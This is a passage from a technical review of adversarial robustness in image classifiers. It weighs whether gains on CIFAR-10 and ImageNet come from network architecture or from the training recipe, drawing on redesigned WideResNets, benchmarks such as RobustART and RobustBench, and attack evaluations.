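The activation function may explain the difference in gains. The redesigned networks use SiLU, and so do the standard networks of Wang and colleagues. Peng and colleagues give ReLU as their default but do not state which function their CIFAR baselines used. If it was ReLU, the gains over those baselines include the effect of switching to SiLU, while the gains over Wang and colleagues' networks come only from the other changes. Shihua Huang's team found that SiLU beat ReLU under a similarly long recipe.

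The baseline for 50 million images has exactly the same clean and robust accuracy as Wang's published network, so Peng and colleagues evidently took it from there. This row therefore compares two networks that use SiLU, but the rows above it may not. The drop in the gain from 1.31 to 0.38 could come from the change of baseline as well as from the extra data. With Wang's baselines throughout, the gain still falls, but only from 0.79 to 0.38.

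That last gain amounts to 38 of the 10,000 test images, from one run of each network. Judging by its layer sizes, the redesigned WRN-70-16 also needs about 1.5 times as much computation per image. As with ViT-L/2, that much extra computation might add about 0.6 points, so the redesign may have no advantage with this recipe at equal training compute. The size of the gain also depends on the attack, since the reported gain under 20-step PGD is 1.39 points.

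Similar caution applies to the plain PGD results. The redesigned WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, reached 52.1%, but Pang's ordinary WRN-34-10 had already reached 52.2% with 46 million parameters and the same type of loss. Pang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy, which may have raised their result slightly, but the baselines in the redesign experiments were probably still far below what standard networks can achieve.

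On ImageNet, the gains are much larger. With standard adversarial training, the redesign added 9.2 points to ResNet-50, 6.5 to ResNet-101 and 6.9 to WRN-101-2, and the redesigned WRN-101-2 had fewer parameters than the original. Weak baselines are unlikely to explain all of this. But Peng and colleagues chose their design by comparing many networks on the same ImageNet validation images they used for the final test, and they did no such search for ResNet-50. When they rebuilt ResNet-50 step by step with fast training, SiLU accounted for about a third of the gain.

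### Benchmarks with shared or tuned settings

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tried to remove differences in training by using the same settings for 49 hand-designed architectures on ImageNet. At similar sizes, transformers resisted attacks best, followed by MLP-Mixers (networks that mix information between image patches with small fully connected layers) and then convolutional networks. Convolutional networks were the most robust to natural corruptions and to differences in image decoding and resizing.

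This ranking probably provides little evidence about adversarially trained networks. Tang and colleagues tested adversarial training separately, as one of more than ten techniques, so the ranking seems to describe networks with ordinary training. DeiT-S's early lead over ResNet-50 disappeared in a matched test with adversarial training.

Training different networks with the same settings can also produce a badly misleading ranking. Peng and colleagues trained a range of ImageNet networks with their fast one-step recipe, and the results mainly reflected how well the recipe suited each network. ConvNeXt-T reached 10.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD, less than half the 21.9% of MobileNetV2, a much smaller network designed for phones. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with a recipe suited to it, and it reached 48.6% under the stronger AutoAttack.

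*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) introduced another large benchmark, ARES-Bench, which tests robustness to natural changes in the data as well as to attacks. The paper argues that single-number measures give an incomplete comparison. This matters for architecture because two networks can swap ranks as the perturbation budget grows, as networks pruned with HARP, HYDRA and Flying Bird did.

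*A Guide to Robust Generalization* combined 40 pretrained models (5 to 90 million parameters) with two losses, three ways of adapting the models and six small datasets, for 1,440 configurations. It tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each configuration, with a 140-minute limit on each search. It trained the models on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 and tested them on clean images, three types of attack and common corruptions.

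When all weights were trained for 50 epochs, a convolutional network came first on every dataset. ConvNeXt-B, which had previously been trained with labels on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, ranked first overall. Two versions of CoAtNet-2, a hybrid that combines convolution with attention, came next. Hybrids did best among the smallest networks.

These results are evidence against the view that attention is naturally more robust, but they do not isolate the effect of architecture. All the large convolutional models were versions of ConvNeXt-B, so the result may reflect that design more than convolution in general. The models also differed in pretraining. Averaged over all datasets and tests, ConvNeXt-B was about 3 points more accurate than the better CoAtNet-2 model, but accuracy varied by almost 5 points among three versions of the smaller ConvNeXt-T that differed only in pretraining.

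The best pretraining also depended on how much adaptation followed. When training lasted only five epochs or changed only the final layer, the top three configurations all started from adversarially pretrained weights. With 50 epochs of full training, the best configuration that started from adversarially pretrained weights ranked ninth. Since the training sets had about 1,000 to 7,000 images, the ranking may not carry over to networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

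### What leaderboards can and cannot show

Croce and colleagues created RobustBench partly because inflated results made it hard to identify the best training ideas. The leaderboard standardizes the test but leaves the training to each research group. The spread in scores among entries with the same architecture shows how much training affects the results.

For the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues list seven WRN-28-10 models trained with generated images but no outside photographs, and their robust accuracy ranges from 60.7% to 67.3%. WRN-70-16 reached 57.1% in 2020 with real images alone and 70.7% with Wang's recipe. The best WRN-28-10 beat an earlier WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million images from an older generator, by 67.3% to 66.1%, with about one-seventh as many parameters. A list of top entries would therefore be a poor way to rank these two architectures.

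Bunzel reports that about a quarter of the networks on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard used additional data. The top entry on each of the survey's four leaderboards uses MeanSparse, the added module whose gains on CIFAR networks disappeared under an adaptive attack. A high rank can therefore come from a weakness in the standard test as well as from a better training recipe.

Bunzel mainly asked how much clean accuracy robust networks lose, and the answer depends heavily on which ordinary networks they are compared with. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks trail the best ordinary classifier by an average of 12.0 points, but ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture by only 7.6. On ImageNet, the gap shrinks from 17.9 to 8.5 points. Much of the apparent loss in accuracy from adversarial training therefore comes from comparing different architectures.

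Even this matching is rough. For 94 of the 184 matched networks, Bunzel used a related architecture, such as WRN-40-8 for WRN-70-16, because no ordinary result existed for the exact one. The ordinary results also come from many sources with different training recipes, so training is not matched.

### The case for architecture

The redesigned network did better in all 30 of the AutoAttack comparisons that Peng and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gains vary, and some may come from extra computation or weak baselines, but they are too consistent to be due to chance. The design still slightly outperformed Wang's well-trained baselines in three of the four comparisons with one million images.

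DenseNet-121 provides more evidence. It has fewer parameters than ResNet-18 but beat it by 3.1 points in Pang's experiments and by 4.2 in those of Mok and colleagues, who used a different training setup.

Better training recipes can also make architecture matter more. With one million generated images and identical settings, Wang's WRN-70-16 was 2.2 points more robust than WRN-28-10. With more data and longer training, the gap between their best versions was 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller network lacks the capacity to use all the images. In a 400-epoch test, going from one million to 50 million images improved the smaller network by only 1.2 points. The larger network needs about seven times as much computation per image.

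### The case for the recipe

Among reasonably large networks, changing the training recipe usually has a larger effect than changing the architecture. The choice of weight decay made a difference of almost six points. With 20 million generated images, training WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 added about 3.5 points, roughly as much as the largest CIFAR-10 gain from the redesign. On ImageNet, Singh's full recipe added 12 to 14 points to networks with a fixed architecture, more than the redesign added to ResNet-50.

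Recipe improvements also seem to carry over well between networks. Huang and colleagues found that using a diffusion model's internal features helped consistently across settings and datasets. Architectural rankings are less stable. RobNet-large-v2 beat WRN-28-10 in its designers' experiments but lost to it in a later test, and the ranking of ReLU and SiLU reversed between a short recipe and a long one. At equal training compute, ViT-B/2 led a well-chosen WideResNet by only about 0.3 points.

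For CIFAR-10 networks of similar size, the evidence favors the training recipe over the architecture. On ImageNet the evidence is more evenly balanced, because the redesign's gains are large and no one has tested it with a recipe as strong as Singh's.

However, we cannot always separate the gains due to architecture from those due to training. Starting from a standard WRN-28-10 with plain PGD training, Peng's redesign added 3.5 points and a switch to TRADES added 3.3, but the two together added only 3.7. Whichever change came first would appear to explain nearly all of the improvement.
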